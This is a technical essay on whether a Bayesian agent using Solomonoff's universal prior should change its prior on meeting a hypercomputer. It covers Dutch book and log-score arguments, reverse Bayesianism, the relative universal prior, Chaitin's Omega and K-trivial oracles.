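Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example with a guaranteed loss of two cents. We can apply the same bets to the box. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the box passing a test. If the box passes, the agent's current prior gives a probability of 0.5 to a certain program halting. But the agent plans to switch to a new prior if the box passes, and the new prior will make this probability 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three bets:

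- Before the test, the agent pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if the box passes.
- Also before the test, the agent sells a ticket worth a dollar if the program halts. The price is 50 cents, which the agent refunds if the box fails the test.
- If the box passes, the agent buys the second ticket back for 60 cents.

| What happens | Bet on the test | Ticket sold | Ticket bought back | Total |
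|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box fails | −2¢ | 0 | no bet | −2¢ |
| The box passes and the program halts | +8¢ | −50¢ | +40¢ | −2¢ |
| The box passes and the program never halts | +8¢ | +50¢ | −60¢ | −2¢ |

The agent sells the ticket for 50 cents and buys it back for 60, losing 10 cents, and the bet on the test spreads this loss over all the outcomes. An agent that conditionalised would value the ticket at 50 cents both times.

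The bookmaker has to know before the test whether the agent's probability will end up too high or too low. If the agent has no plan to switch, the bookmaker may guess wrongly and lose money. The argument therefore counts against a planned switch, but not clearly against an unforeseen one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a guaranteed loss of this kind proves irrationality. A similar set of bets supports Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which tells an agent to give a claim probability r, supposing that it will later give that claim probability r. But someone who expects to take a drug that causes overconfidence has good reason to violate that principle. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* asks whether counterexamples to Reflection should lead us to reject all such arguments, including Lewis's. Gallow argues that such arguments for conditionalisation are invalid.

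Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejects the Dutch book argument for Reflection but defends a version of the rule. He argues that an agent can reasonably expect its probabilities to shift in a way that violates Reflection, as the drug-taker does, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to choose such a shift. The agent with the box would be choosing whether to shift, so Maher's principle is more relevant to Dai's question than Reflection is.

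### What the agent expects to lose by switching

The log score gives another argument for keeping the prior. If an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the next bit being 1 and announces 0.7, its expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits. If it announces 0.9, it loses less when a 1 arrives but much more when a 0 does, and its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.10 bits. By the agent's own probabilities, announcing 0.9 raises its expected loss by about 0.22 bits a round.

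An agent never expects to reduce its log loss by announcing probabilities other than its own. If it has probabilities p and announces q, its expected extra loss is Σ p log₂(p/q). Since ln y is never more than y − 1, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero when the p's sum to one and the q's to no more than one. The expected extra loss is therefore never negative. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The same proof works for strings of any length, so after any history the agent expects its own posterior to do at least as well as any replacement.

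The proof requires the agent's probabilities to sum to one, and M's do not. Normalised M never gives a string a lower probability than M does, so an agent using M can switch to normalised M without ever increasing its loss. But an agent that already uses normalised M expects no gain from any further change.

This argument supports every prior equally, which makes it weaker than it looks. An agent certain of L expects to lose a third of a bit per round by adopting H, and an agent certain of H expects the same loss from adopting L. They cannot both be right, so an agent's confidence in its prior is not evidence that the prior is good.

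The expected loss from switching can also be very small. The agent with the box would give half its weight to its old prior, so by dominance its total log loss can exceed the old prior's by at most one bit, however long the game lasts.

If the box is an oracle and the agent only has to predict its answers in a fixed order, the agent can also gain only modestly from replacing its prior. M's loss on the first million answers is at most about 30 bits plus a constant, while the new prior's loss is at most one bit.

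The gain is much larger if the sequence goes against the old prior. Suppose the old prior gave every bit so far a probability below 0.51, and the agent can use the box to work out which bit the same rule picks next. A person who saw this happen a thousand times would expect it to continue. If the agent gave half its weight to that hypothesis and it was true, its log loss over the next million rounds would be at most one bit, while the old prior's would be more than 970,000 bits. An agent that maximizes its expected log score would still refuse to replace its prior, because it calculates the expectation with the old prior.

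### Paying for answers

An agent that refuses a new prior may still give up some utility to consult the box. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, as long as the agent conditionalises on what it learns and looking doesn't otherwise affect its options or their results. The information lets the agent choose the best act for each answer instead of one act for every case, and the agent can still do what it would have done without the answer.

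Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to a program halting, and wins a dollar for guessing correctly whether it does. Without asking the box, it guesses "halts" and expects to win 70 cents. If it is sure the box is right, it expects to win the full dollar by asking, so the answer is worth 30 cents. If it thinks the box is right 90% of the time, whether or not the program halts, the answer is worth 20 cents. If it thinks the box is right only 60% of the time, hearing "never halts" would lower its probability of halting to about 0.61. It would still guess "halts", so the answer would neither raise nor lower its expected winnings.

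Under the log score, new evidence in the form of an answer from the box that the agent fully trusts reduces its expected loss on this question from 0.88 bits to zero. Switching to a probability of 0.9 without consulting the box only changes how the agent responds to the evidence it has, and raises its expected loss to 1.10 bits.

The agent uses its old prior to estimate how useful an answer would be, so to buy the box it must already expect the answers to be informative. M can learn that they are, as the theorems about selected bits show. Buying the box therefore doesn't break any rule about priors, even if the agent and the box together might count as an agent with a new prior.

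### Plans to switch are already part of the prior

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky objects to a change of prior on the grounds that an agent needs a prior before it can learn anything. If some observation makes the agent decide to learn differently, it must already believe that the observation calls for that change, so the decision to switch is a result of the prior. This objection doesn't depend on bets or scores.

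*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) makes part of this precise. Suppose a fixed rule determines what the agent will forecast after every history, including when it will switch priors. Multiplying its forecasts for successive bits gives a probability for every string, and these probabilities form a single coherent prior, which Sterkenburg and de Heide call the completed agent measure. An agent that used this prior from the beginning and never switched would make the same next-bit forecasts.

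The difference appears in forecasts further ahead. In the betting example, the agent's initial probability that the box passes and the program halts is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, but its plan to switch implies 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The bookmaker profits from this mismatch. If the agent started with 0.12, it could follow the same plan after the test without breaking the rule or exposing itself to the bets.

An agent can therefore be ready to trust a hypercomputer without changing its prior, if that prior gives the relevant hypothesis some weight. M's mixture includes every computable rule for switching between computable forecasters, but not the hypothesis that the box will always answer correctly, because no program can generate those answers. However well the box does in tests, conditionalising M will never lead the agent to that hypothesis, so an agent using M has no reason under Yudkowsky's condition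 to adopt the new prior.

### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* acknowledges that, strictly speaking, a Bayesian must choose its hypotheses before seeing the data, and that science seldom works this way. For example, astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein found the theory that explains it, so they could not have given general relativity a probability when they collected the data.

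*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of an inspector who tests a restaurant's food for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless, but even then its probability is only about 1 in 3,000. It occurs to her only then that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

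A standard Bayesian agent could never accept this explanation, because a hypothesis outside its original list has a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything the agent hasn't thought of and has no definite probability. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent takes it out of the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities, so a careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. If the inspector decides that contaminated strips should have had a prior probability of 1% among the three hypotheses, their posterior probability is about 98%.

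The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar principle, reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent keeps the ratios among its old probabilities when it becomes aware of something new. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether Bayesians can extend their usual conservatism to such cases. According to a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, they conclude that keeping the ratios isn't right in general and defend a more restricted principle.

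The box example shows why keeping old probability ratios can be a mistake. Suppose a buyer gives equal probabilities to "the box is honest" and "the box is a trick", and then learns about a kind of trick they had never considered. If "a trick" meant any trick at all, the discovery should make a trick more probable relative to honesty. If it meant only the tricks they already knew about, the old ratio can stay. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) therefore has the agent first revise the possibilities it is aware of, and only then extend its probabilities to them.

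Schipper (2025) goes further and allows the agent to dismiss its prior. The agent considers several priors, trusts each to some degree, and uses the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it updates the priors and its confidence in them by reverse Bayesianism, then again uses the one it trusts most. Even slight doubt about the old prior can then lead to changes that don't look like reverse Bayesianism.

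An agent that allows new hypotheses can keep accepting bad ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent already has the true hypothesis but keeps receiving new ones that predict tails with certainty on the next toss. If it always gives the latest one a probability somewhat above one tenth, its forecasts never converge on the truth. Hypotheses fitted to past data make this worse. After ten typical tosses, a hypothesis built to match all ten needs a prior of only 1 in 200 to reach a posterior above one tenth.

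Sterkenburg and de Heide solve this by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting past data and limiting the total weight they can receive. For example, the agent could give the first new hypothesis a quarter of the total current weight, the second an eighth, the third a sixteenth and so on. However many hypotheses it added, its total loss would exceed that of its original prior by less than 0.8 bits.

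None of this gives an agent using M a reason to change its prior, unless the new hypothesis is uncomputable. M already includes every computable hypothesis, and Hutter argues that it gives less weight to those constructed to fit known evidence, because their descriptions must contain that evidence. Humans don't have such a complete list, and might never have thought of a hypercomputer before seeing one.

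### Hypotheses with zero probability

An agent may also understand a hypothesis but give it zero probability. Conditionalisation multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis and divides the result by the overall probability of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that an agent must give every possible hypothesis a prior above zero, however unlikely it seems.

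Even a prior that seems neutral can give zero probability to a reasonable hypothesis. Hutter considers an agent that treats every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Because there are infinitely many proportions, each has zero probability. After seeing 100 black ravens, the agent is about 99% sure that the next one will be black, but it still gives zero probability to all future ravens being black. If it had initially given half its weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, that hypothesis would now have probability 101/102.

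M avoids this problem for ravens, because "always black" is a computable sequence, but it still has the problem for the hypothesis that the box will always answer correctly. Hutter considers it safe to ignore uncomputable environments and notes that finding an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, but Dai asks about an agent that has found one.

The agent cannot detect this problem by examining its own expectations. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to converging on the truth. It does so even if the truth lies outside its prior, because it gives zero probability to the data that would prevent convergence. This problem is the strongest reason for an agent using M to break the rule, but the agent cannot derive that reason from its own prior.

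### Reasoners with limited time

An agent that uses M exactly also has unlimited time to calculate. People don't, so when they seem to adopt a new prior, they may only be correcting or extending an unfinished calculation. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) describes a reasoner that works with one model at a time and searches for others. When an alternative becomes more probable than the current model, the reasoner adopts it and starts searching for similar models. Hypotheses invented just to explain anomalies tend to fail because their prior probabilities are low.

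This reasoner replaces its working model, but it judges each candidate by prior probabilities and past data, much as a Bayesian with a complete list of models would. The comparison takes a lot of work because the reasoner has to remember all the earlier data and calculate how probable each new model makes them. In practice, it may have to estimate those probabilities.

Mathematical facts cause a similar difficulty. The standard rules of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of one, so an ideal agent has nothing to learn from a proof. A person who gives a probability of 0.7 to a program halting, and then proves that it never halts, has to change their forecasts even though they have observed nothing new about the world. Keeping the 0.7 because it was in their prior would be a mistake. The same is true if a box they have reason to trust gives them the answer, although they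 could also treat its output as ordinary evidence.

Humans also don't assign precise probabilities to every possible history. The Dutch book argument can still apply to a person who announces a definite plan for changing their probabilities. But when a person first takes hypercomputers seriously, they often have no earlier probability that the new one could conflict with.

### Can any prior claim to be the right one?

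Sterkenburg describes the establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, an agent must have coherent probabilities and update them by conditionalisation, but it doesn't need any particular prior. M's exclusion of uncomputable hypotheses is then one more assumption without an absolute justification.

Bayesians who accept this view can still disagree about changing priors. The philosopher Simon Huttegger treats conditionalisation as a core principle, while Colin Howson does not. Sterkenburg and de Heide quote Howson as replying "so what?" to the complaint that an agent's probabilities may be inconsistent over time. For Howson, Bayesian reasoning is a way to get from the probabilities before a test to those after it, and the requirement of coherence need not apply when the agent changes its model.

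If no prior has an absolute justification, the agent with the box cannot prove that its new prior is the right one either. But it can still know that adding the new hypothesis will increase its total log loss by at most one bit, because that limit holds for every sequence, whether or not the box is an oracle.

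## An agent and its hypercomputer treated as one agent

Dai suggested that an agent and its hypercomputer might together count as an extended agent with an uncomputable prior, which might do better than Solomonoff's prior, M. For that to happen, some uncomputable prior must do better than M, and the extended agent must have such a prior. A single example is enough to prove that both are possible.

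### A prior that beats M

Suppose a prior ρ gives half its weight to M and half to the hypothesis that the data will be the binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω:

ρ(x) = ½ M(x) + ½ C(x),

where C(x) is 1 if the string x matches the first digits of Ω and 0 if it doesn't.

For every string, ρ(x) is at least half of M(x), so ρ's log loss never exceeds M's by more than one bit. If the data are the digits of Ω, ρ(x) stays above one half, so ρ's total loss is always below one bit.

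M predicts the digits of Ω no better than coin flipping, up to a constant. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) recounts Gregory Chaitin's discovery that Ω is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, even though a program can approximate it from below. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every statistical test that a program can apply. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use an equivalent definition by Leonid Levin, under which a sequence is random if, for some constant c and every n, M gives its first n bits a probability of at most c × 2^(−n). M therefore loses at least n − log₂ c bits on the first n digits of Ω.

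Suppose, for example, that M gives every digit of Ω a probability of exactly one half. Then ρ gives the first digit a probability of 3/4, the second 5/6 and the third 9/10. After ten digits, ρ's total log loss is 0.9986 bits and M's is 10 bits. After 1,000 digits, ρ's is still less than one bit and M's is 1,000, so ρ leads by more than 999 bits.

Suppose the data match Ω for ten digits and differ at the eleventh. ρ gave that eleventh bit a probability of only 1/2,050, so it loses 11 bits in that round. Its total loss is then 12 bits, compared with 11 for M. The two make identical forecasts from then on, so ρ's total stays exactly one bit higher.

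The real M does not have to give each digit a probability of one half. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a random sequence on which the forecasts of at least one version of M do not converge to one half. Levin's condition constrains the total loss, so M can predict better than coin flipping in some rounds only if it loses nearly all of that gain in others.

An uncomputable prior can therefore do better than Solomonoff induction, but ρ is a very narrow improvement. If one extra bit comes before the digits of Ω, ρ soon loses its advantage. An agent also can't calculate ρ's forecasts without some source of those digits.

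### How conditionalisation produces the new prior

Let a device supply that source. Before each data bit arrives, it displays the next digit of Ω. The agent doesn't know what the device is. It gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the device has nothing to do with the data, which M predicts, and half to the hypothesis that each data bit copies the digit just displayed. Under both hypotheses, the displayed digits are like coin flips. For n displayed digits d and n data bits x, its prior is

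P(d, x) = 2^(−n) × [½ M(x) + ½ S(d, x)],

where S(d, x) is 1 if the two strings are the same and 0 otherwise.

The agent conditionalises on everything it sees. An outside observer who ignores the display records only the data and the agent's forecasts for them. By the chain rule, multiplying those forecasts gives a probability for the whole data string:

R(x) = P(x₁ | d₁) × P(x₂ | d₁, x₁, d₂) × P(x₃ | d₁, x₁, d₂, x₂, d₃) × …

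Each factor is a ratio whose numerator cancels the denominator of the next, apart from a factor of one half for the newly displayed digit. These factors of one half also cancel, which leaves R(x) = ½ M(x) + ½ S(d, x). Since the displayed digits are those of Ω, R is the prior ρ.

The agent itself doesn't need to compute anything uncomputable. If we replace M in P with coin flipping, anyone could work out each forecast from the displayed digits with pencil and paper. The combined system would still lose less than one bit on the digits of Ω, while M's loss grows without limit.

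The same construction works for other agents and devices if the answers depend only on the questions, and the agent's questions depend only on the data and answers so far. The data then determine every answer the agent has seen, and therefore its next forecast. Multiplying the forecasts gives R as before, and R is in general uncomputable. In the example, R gives the first n digits of Ω a probability above one half for every n, while M's probability for them shrinks to zero. M therefore does not dominate this R, but it would if R were computable.

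R differs from what the agent believed before it switched the device on. The agent then had no idea what the device would display, so it gave a probability of around 2^(−1,000) to the data matching the first 1,000 digits of Ω. The agent itself counts the display as evidence, so it observes 2,000 bits and loses 1,000 bits on the display and less than one on the data. When we treat the agent and the device as one agent, the display is part of the calculation, and we score only the data.

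So Dai's two thoughts are compatible. The agent obeys the rule against changing priors, because P never changes. The extended agent has an uncomputable prior, which describes how the agent and its hypercomputer together forecast one bit at a time.

### Three predictors on the same data

The prior ρ covers only one use of one device, while the relative universal prior covers every use that a program could make of it. To define this prior, we take the machine that defines M and add a tape holding all the answers of an oracle A, which programs can read at any time. Then M^A(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program consists of coin flips. M^A dominates every probability assignment that a program can compute using A, just as M dominates the computable ones.

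On data x, the oracle saves log₂ M^A(x) − log₂ M(x) bits. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this saving is never negative and never exceeds either M's loss on the data or its loss on the oracle's answers. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) uses a similar measure, the amount by which access to the halting answers shortens an object's description. For example, the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω take about 1,000 bits to describe. With the halting answers, a program can compute the digits, so the description only has to specify how many to print, which takes at most about 20 bits. The saving is therefore at least 980 bits, minus a constant.

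The table compares the log losses, in bits and ignoring constants, of M without the device, a version of M that reads the answers as inputs, and the relative universal prior. Here A is a halting oracle, and the agent receives the answers it needs in time.

| Data | M without the device | M with the answers | Relative universal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 binary digits of π | 0 | 0 | 0 |
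| 1,000 typical coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Halting answers for the first 2^20 programs | at most 30 | 0 | 0 |
| First 1,000 digits of Ω | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 bits chosen to go against the relative universal prior | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The device makes a large difference only for the digits of Ω. It isn't needed to predict the digits of π, and it doesn't help with coin flips. Consulting A doesn't help with the sequence in the last row either, because predicting that sequence takes a stronger oracle.

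M with the oracle's answers matches the relative universal prior under two conditions. It has to treat the answers as inputs, assigning probabilities only to the data, and it has to receive them before it needs them. Suppose a k-bit program that consults the oracle would lose L bits on the data. If, in each round, the agent has already received every answer the program looks up, the program can read them from the history instead. That makes the program one of M's hypotheses, so M loses at most L + k bits plus a constant. If the agent receives the complete list of answers before the first round, reading the input is equivalent to consulting the oracle, and the two priors agree up to a constant factor.

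The relative universal prior never does more than a constant worse than the agent. If the agent chooses its questions by a computable rule, a program with the oracle can reproduce the questions, look up the answers and approximate the agent's joint prior from below.

### When seeing the answers is not enough

If an agent uses ordinary M, it must predict the answers as well as the data, and this can mislead it. Suppose a device displays 30 digits before the first data bit, and all of them happen to be 0. Under one hypothesis, the digits are coin flips and the data bit will copy the last one. Under a rival hypothesis, the device always displays 0 and the data bit will be 1. The rival starts with a millionth of the first hypothesis's weight, but it gave the display about a billion times the probability, so it is now about a thousand times as probable. The agent therefore confidently expects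 a 1, but the bit is 0. A mixture that treats the display as input would have kept the odds at a million to one in favour of copying.

Such errors can add up. In the classification example, Bauwens and Kuznetsov deliberately chose inputs that made ordinary M's total error on the labels arbitrarily large, so the result doesn't show that an oracle's answers would have the same effect.

Ordinary M can also do better. Any computable probability assignment over answers and data splits into a computable forecaster for the answers and another for the data. Bauwens showed in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (2013) that this fails for some assignments that a program can only approximate from below. On some sequences, two universal forecasters, one for the odd bits and one for the even bits, have a much larger total loss than M has on the whole sequence,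 so M must beat at least one of them on the bits that forecaster predicts. Bauwens and Maria Marchenko proved in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) that the anomaly disappears if programs have limited memory.

An agent that has received only m yes-or-no answers from its hypercomputer can lead M by at most m bits plus a constant, provided an ordinary program could calculate its forecasts from those answers. If a coin answered the questions at random instead, an ordinary program could simulate the agent and the coin together, so M dominates the resulting mixture of forecasts. The coin gives the hypercomputer's m answers with probability 2^(−m), and the agent then makes the same forecasts. M's probability for the data is therefore at least 2^(−m) times the probability the agent assigns with its hypercomputer, up to a constant factor. With 100 answers, the agent must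 still lose about 900 bits on the first 1,000 digits of Ω.

Within this limit, an agent can predict the halting answers for the first 2^20 programs by asking 21 well-chosen questions. It first asks whether at least half of the programs halt, by asking about a program that runs them all and stops once half have halted. Each further question halves the remaining range, until the agent knows exactly how many halt. A program can then reconstruct all the answers from that number.

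Finally, an agent might never try the device. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For prediction, changing the universal machine increases total prediction loss by at most a constant. No such guarantee is known for AIXI, and they describe cases in which an unlucky choice of machine makes it behave very badly. If the machine gives most of the weight to a hypothesis on which touching the device ends all reward forever, the agent never touches it and so never sees evidence that the hypothesis is false. Its joint prior is therefore the same as it would be without the device.

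### Why access matters more than the prior

Giving M the hypercomputer's answers as input saves about 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 digits of Ω. Then replacing M with the relative universal prior saves at most a constant number of additional bits.

A hypercomputer inside the agent is not enough either. The agent's hypotheses must be able to read the hypercomputer's results, through observations or an oracle tape, and to use them. An agent that calculated M exactly could also work out the digits of Ω. If it still forecast with M, it would lose about 1,000 bits on them, because the programs in M cannot read the results of its calculations. An agent whose only hypotheses are two biased coins would gain nothing from any device, because neither hypothesis can use the device's output.

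The relative universal prior has one advantage that these losses don't reflect. Demski told Dai that he wanted a prior that would explicitly recognise a halting oracle in the environment, given enough evidence. The relative universal prior can do this because it gives a positive probability to the device answering every question correctly, forever. Ordinary M gives that zero probability, and the version that treats answers as inputs assigns no probabilities to future answers. An agent might need such probabilities to decide whether to pay for a lifetime's supply of answers.

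### Where the agent ends

In an informal online discussion in 2011, people asked whether an agent using M could exploit a halting oracle in its world as well as a human could. One participant suggested a contest to predict the digits of Ω, which the human would calculate with the oracle and M would treat as random. Somebody asked whether M's programs already included "ask the oracle", and someone replied that they don't. But participants also raised the possibility that M would do better if the oracle were an ordinary part of its environment.

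The contest compares a human and a device, treated as one agent, with M on its own. If M is given the same answers from the device, the theorems about selected bits apply, and normalised M learns to use the answers. The human still has the advantage of choosing what to ask, which M alone does not do.

The boundary is also harder to draw when the agent finds the device partway through the data. Suppose the data are the digits of Ω and the agent finds the device after 1,000 of them. It loses about 1,000 bits before the discovery and at most about one bit afterwards. A single joint prior describes this whole history, and it gives the first 2,000 digits a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000). We could instead treat the device as part of the agent all along and assign the agent the relative universal prior from the start. The forecasts after the discovery would be nearly the same, but this would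 misdescribe the first 1,000 forecasts, which were guesses.

The joint prior exists only if the data determine when the agent finds the hypercomputer. If the agent could have found it a week later after seeing the same data, the data alone don't determine its forecasts, so the discovery has to go into the history as an observation.

Ebtekar and colleagues place the boundary differently, putting all of an observer's background information on the oracle tape, including anything the observer can look up, such as the contents of a hard drive or a snapshot of the web. Moving information from the history to the tape can change forecasts. Suppose the background is a long run of zeros. If the zeros are in the history, the probability that a 1 comes next tends to zero as the run grows. If they are on the tape and the predictor starts with an empty history, that probability stays above a fixed positive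 number, because some programs print a 1 without reading the tape.

The two arrangements have different guarantees. Suppose an agent faces 50 tasks in a row and is compared with a 200-bit program. If the agent treats earlier tasks as history, its total loss over all 50 tasks exceeds the program's by at most 200 bits plus a constant. If it starts afresh each time with the earlier tasks on the tape, the bound is 200 bits per task, or 10,000 in total. In return, the guarantee holds for each task separately, even against a program that is good at only that task.

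If the background information is finite, it makes no mathematical difference whether it belongs to the oracle or to the universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can write a finite tape into the description of another universal machine, whose ordinary M then equals the relative universal prior. A device that answers questions only about programs of up to 1,000 bits is an example. The first 1,000 digits of Ω determine all its answers, so it can never save M more than about 1,000 bits. An agent joined to it starts from a better point, but its advantage over M is still bounded by a constant. Only an unlimited device can remove that bound, and some unlimited devices don't remove it either.

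Over a finite game, a notebook can help an agent predict as well as a hypercomputer can. Suppose 1,000 data bits copy the digits of Ω and another 1,000 copy coin flips recorded beforehand in the notebook. An agent with only the hypercomputer loses about 1,000 bits on the coin flips, and an agent with only the notebook loses about 1,000 bits on the digits of Ω. In general, when two agents use relative universal priors with different oracles, the first agent's loss minus the second's equals the information about the data that only the second's oracle provides, minus the information that only the first's provides, up to a constant.

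*The Extended Mind* (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument relies on the fact that he always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

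Dai's black box, which answers one question an hour, would be a doubtful case by these standards. The agent with the display is 50% confident in its device at first and about 99.9% confident after ten successful copies. On Clark and Chalmers's view, such a device might gradually become part of the agent. But the joint prior describes the combined system from the first digit, however much the agent trusts the device.

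Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue against Clark and Chalmers that connecting an object to a thinker doesn't make the object part of the thinker. The derivation of R can't settle this, because it works for any source of information. We could also use it to treat a weather forecaster and a barometer as one agent. So the existence of a joint prior isn't evidence that the hypercomputer is part of the agent's mind.

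Ebtekar and colleagues don't need to draw such a line, because they measure how accessible information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, or knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the text. A library containing every possible book would be useless, because the directions to a particular book would be as long as its text. Likewise, a hypercomputer's answers are valuable when short programs can find the ones relevant to the data.

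## Which uncomputable physics would help an agent?

Physics could be uncomputable without containing a halting oracle. A process might produce sequences that no program can print, or depend on quantities that no program can calculate, and still give an agent nothing it could use. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini therefore separates a bold version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that every physical process is computable, from a modest version, which holds only that programs can compute every function that people could compute by physical means. A process refutes the modest version only if someone can set its input, read its output and run it again, and knows in advance which function it is supposed to compute. An agent that wants answers to questions it chooses needs physics that refutes the modest version.

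### Random sources

Quantum measurements may already refute the bold version. There are only countably many programs, and a fair coin produces any particular infinite sequence with probability zero, so an infinite sequence of flips almost surely matches no program's output. *Turing's Titanic Machine?*, a survey of challenges to Turing's model of computation, reports a result by Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil that quantum randomness entails uncomputability under reasonable assumptions. This is not a problem for M, because its hypotheses include the fair coin.

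In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a fair coin does not let a machine compute any particular uncomputable sequence. If a machine with a coin has a positive probability of printing a given sequence, some program without a coin prints it too.

Suppose the machine prints the sequence s with probability 1/1,000. Then there is some opening run of flips after which it prints s with probability above one half. A program can contain that run and find each bit of s by simulating the machine on more and more continuations, until continuations with a combined probability above one half agree on the bit. More than half of all continuations lead to s, so the agreed bit is correct. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) credits a classical theorem of this kind to Gerald Sacks, and takes it to refute the objection that, by making random choices,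 a computer could compute a function that no deterministic device can.

A machine that copies its fair coin flips almost surely prints an uncomputable sequence. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, suspects that this makes the 1956 theorem nonsense, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine almost surely prints a different sequence on each run. The digits of Ω also look random to every program, and they encode which programs halt, but coin flips will almost never produce them.

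Flipping a coin doesn't improve forecasts under the log score either. If an agent flips a coin to decide whether to give the next bit a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, its expected loss is 1.74 bits, while announcing the average, 0.5, loses one bit. Averaging the probabilities that the flips might lead the agent to assign also does at least as well on whole strings. If the agent's method is computable, so is this average, and M dominates it. M's loss therefore exceeds the agent's expected loss by at most a constant on any sequence fixed independently of the coin.

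Randomness does help when an agent has to choose, as in the forced guessing game. It can also help with tasks that have many right answers. Suppose the task is to write a list whose nth number differs from whatever program n outputs when given n. No program can do this, because its output when given its own number would have to differ from itself. But a machine that picks the nth number at random from 2^(n+1) possibilities succeeds with probability at least one half. *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (Hölzl and Porter, 2019) surveys collections of sequences from which a machine with a coin can produce some member with positive probability, though not one chosen in advance.

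A random source also helps an agent predict a copy of that source, as the notebook of recorded coin flips did, but the agent can't query the source.

The 1956 theorem applies only if the coin's bias is a computable number. If a coin landed heads with probability Ω, the share of heads would gradually reveal Ω's digits, and so which programs halt. A million flips would give about ten binary digits. Each further digit would take four times as many flips, so 100 digits would take around 10^60 flips.

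Martin Davis, a leading critic of hypercomputation, objected that one such proposal, a neural network with uncomputable numbers as weights, produces uncomputable output only because it is given uncomputable input. The objection is strong against anyone who claims to build such a device, but an agent might find such a number in nature. Suppose the nth binary digit of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, showed whether program n halts. Physicists know this constant to roughly one part in ten billion, or about 33 binary digits. Their measurements would have supplied about 33 answers, which could save M at most 33 bits plus a constant.

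### Oracles that save almost nothing

An oracle can answer uncomputable questions perfectly and still be almost useless. Its answers form an infinite binary sequence A. A description of the first n bits of any sequence also specifies n, so it takes at least K(n) bits, up to a constant. A is K-trivial if there is a fixed b such that, for every n, K(n) + b bits are enough to describe its first n bits. All computable sequences are K-trivial, and so are some uncomputable ones. Robert Solovay constructed the first uncomputable example in 1975.

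*Lowness properties and randomness* (Nies, 2006) describes a simpler construction. The builder starts with all 0s and assigns a short description to each initial stretch of the sequence. The builder may later change a 0 to a 1, but must then replace the descriptions of all the stretches that include it. Since no description may be the beginning of another, each description of k bits uses up 2^(−k) of a limited supply. A change at position x wastes at most half the sum of 2^(−K(y)) over all y greater than x, and this bound becomes arbitrarily small as x grows.

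To make the sequence uncomputable, the builder must ensure that every program gets some bit wrong. The builder allows a waste of at most 1/4 for the first program, 1/8 for the second and so on. When a program prints a 0 at a position late enough that changing the sequence there wastes no more than that program's limit, the builder changes the sequence's bit to 1 and ignores the program from then on. A program that never prints such a 0 prints only finitely many 0s, but the finished sequence contains infinitely many, so that program is wrong too.

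Nies proved, partly in joint work with Denis Hirschfeldt, that the K-trivial sequences are exactly the oracles that shorten no description by more than a constant. These sequences are also exactly the oracles that leave every random sequence random. A forecaster that consults such an oracle still loses 1,000 bits, up to a constant, on the first 1,000 digits of Ω.

With an oracle A that shortens descriptions by at most a constant, the relative universal prior can still beat M by more than any constant. If the data are A itself, the relative universal prior's total loss stays below a constant, while M's grows without limit because A is uncomputable. The two priors are therefore not equivalent.

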